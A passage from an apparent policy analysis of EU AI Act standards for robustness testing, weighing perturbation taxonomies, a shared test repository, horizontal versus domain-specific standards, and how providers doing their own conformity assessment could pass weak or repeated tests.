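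This would be much more useful to the provider than an instruction to choose relevant perturbations. But Tamponi and colleagues ask for an exhaustive taxonomy in each domain while accepting that nobody can identify every risk. Providers would still have to look for perturbations that the taxonomy omits, and an incomplete taxonomy might discourage them from doing so.

If the repository later added a better test, following it would not by itself give a provider a presumption of conformity. Only harmonised standards give that presumption, and the Commission assesses a standard before citing it. The harmonised standard could, however, require providers to consider the current repository and explain in writing why they left out any relevant test.

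Maintaining the repository could also be difficult. Tamponi and colleagues say that a similar catalogue from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is out of date. Providers may also prefer to contribute tests that their own products pass. The repository would be more valuable if providers had to submit the failures they found along with the methods, though many would hesitate to reveal those failures to competitors or attackers.

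A sandbox does not guarantee a good test either. AESIA developed its guide within Spain's pilot sandbox, with participating companies, technical advisers and an expert group, and the guide still includes the 5% test.

### Few standards or many?

JRC favours a small number of horizontal standards, with additions where necessary for particular sectors or types of system, such as computer vision and language processing. Since standards may not be able to prescribe how to measure robustness in every system, JRC says they should set clear criteria for choosing measures and define the conditions for testing. It also warns that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would be counterproductive.

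Tamponi and colleagues doubt that a few standards can be both general enough for every system and specific enough to guide a provider. The ISO/IEC draft suggests that some rules can be both, since it is sensible for any system to set thresholds in advance, test each part of the domain and use properly matched data. But the requirement to justify the choice of perturbations is only as effective as the person who checks the justification, and someone who knows nothing about police reports might accept the 5% test.

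A further standard for each high-risk area would need many of the same experts who already work on the joint committee's standards. The committee had 37 standardisation activities in 2024, and JRC reported that members often struggled to agree. The separate project on robustness opened more than three years after M/593. But a specific list could be cheaper for a small company to follow than a general rule, because the company would not have to hire specialists to interpret the rule.

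Domain standards could also fragment the rules. Tamponi and colleagues reply that this will not happen if all the domain standards build on the same horizontal standards. Shared terms would help, but two domain standards could still set different requirements for no good reason. For example, if the healthcare standard measured image noise on one scale and the migration standard on another, a company that sold the same tuberculosis network to clinics and visa authorities would have to run the noise test twice and learn nothing new. Different requirements are justified when testing for swapped X-rays, because visa applicants have more reason to cheat than patients do. The horizontal standard should therefore set the scales, and the domain standards should specify which tests are needed.

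Some lists may also be better organised by data type than by domain. Kidney slides, chest X-rays and a patient's chatbot all belong to healthcare but share few perturbations. The chatbot has more in common with the police system, since both must handle typing errors, dialect and missing facts. The committee could write one list for text and another for images, following JRC's example of additions for language and vision, and use the domain standards to specify which errors do the most harm. This would take fewer documents than a complete list for every domain.

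Any of these arrangements would leave some room for easy tests. JRC notes that either the provider or an outside organisation may assess conformity, depending on the system. A provider who assesses its own system can choose the perturbations, run the tests, judge the results and repeat the tests. AESIA tells providers to revise the system or the experiments until they reach the robustness goal. That is reasonable if the system improves, but an unchanged system can also pass by chance. The system in the earlier table, which has a true failure rate of 7%, has a 59% chance of passing at least one of five tests with 100 new cases each. A standard could require providers to record the test plan beforehand and report every attempt.

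If a standard included a detailed list of perturbations, the provider could train the system on exactly those, much as rotated training images helped Berghoff and colleagues' sign recognisers. An outside assessor could counter this by publishing the types of perturbation in advance but keeping the test cases and some combinations of perturbations secret.
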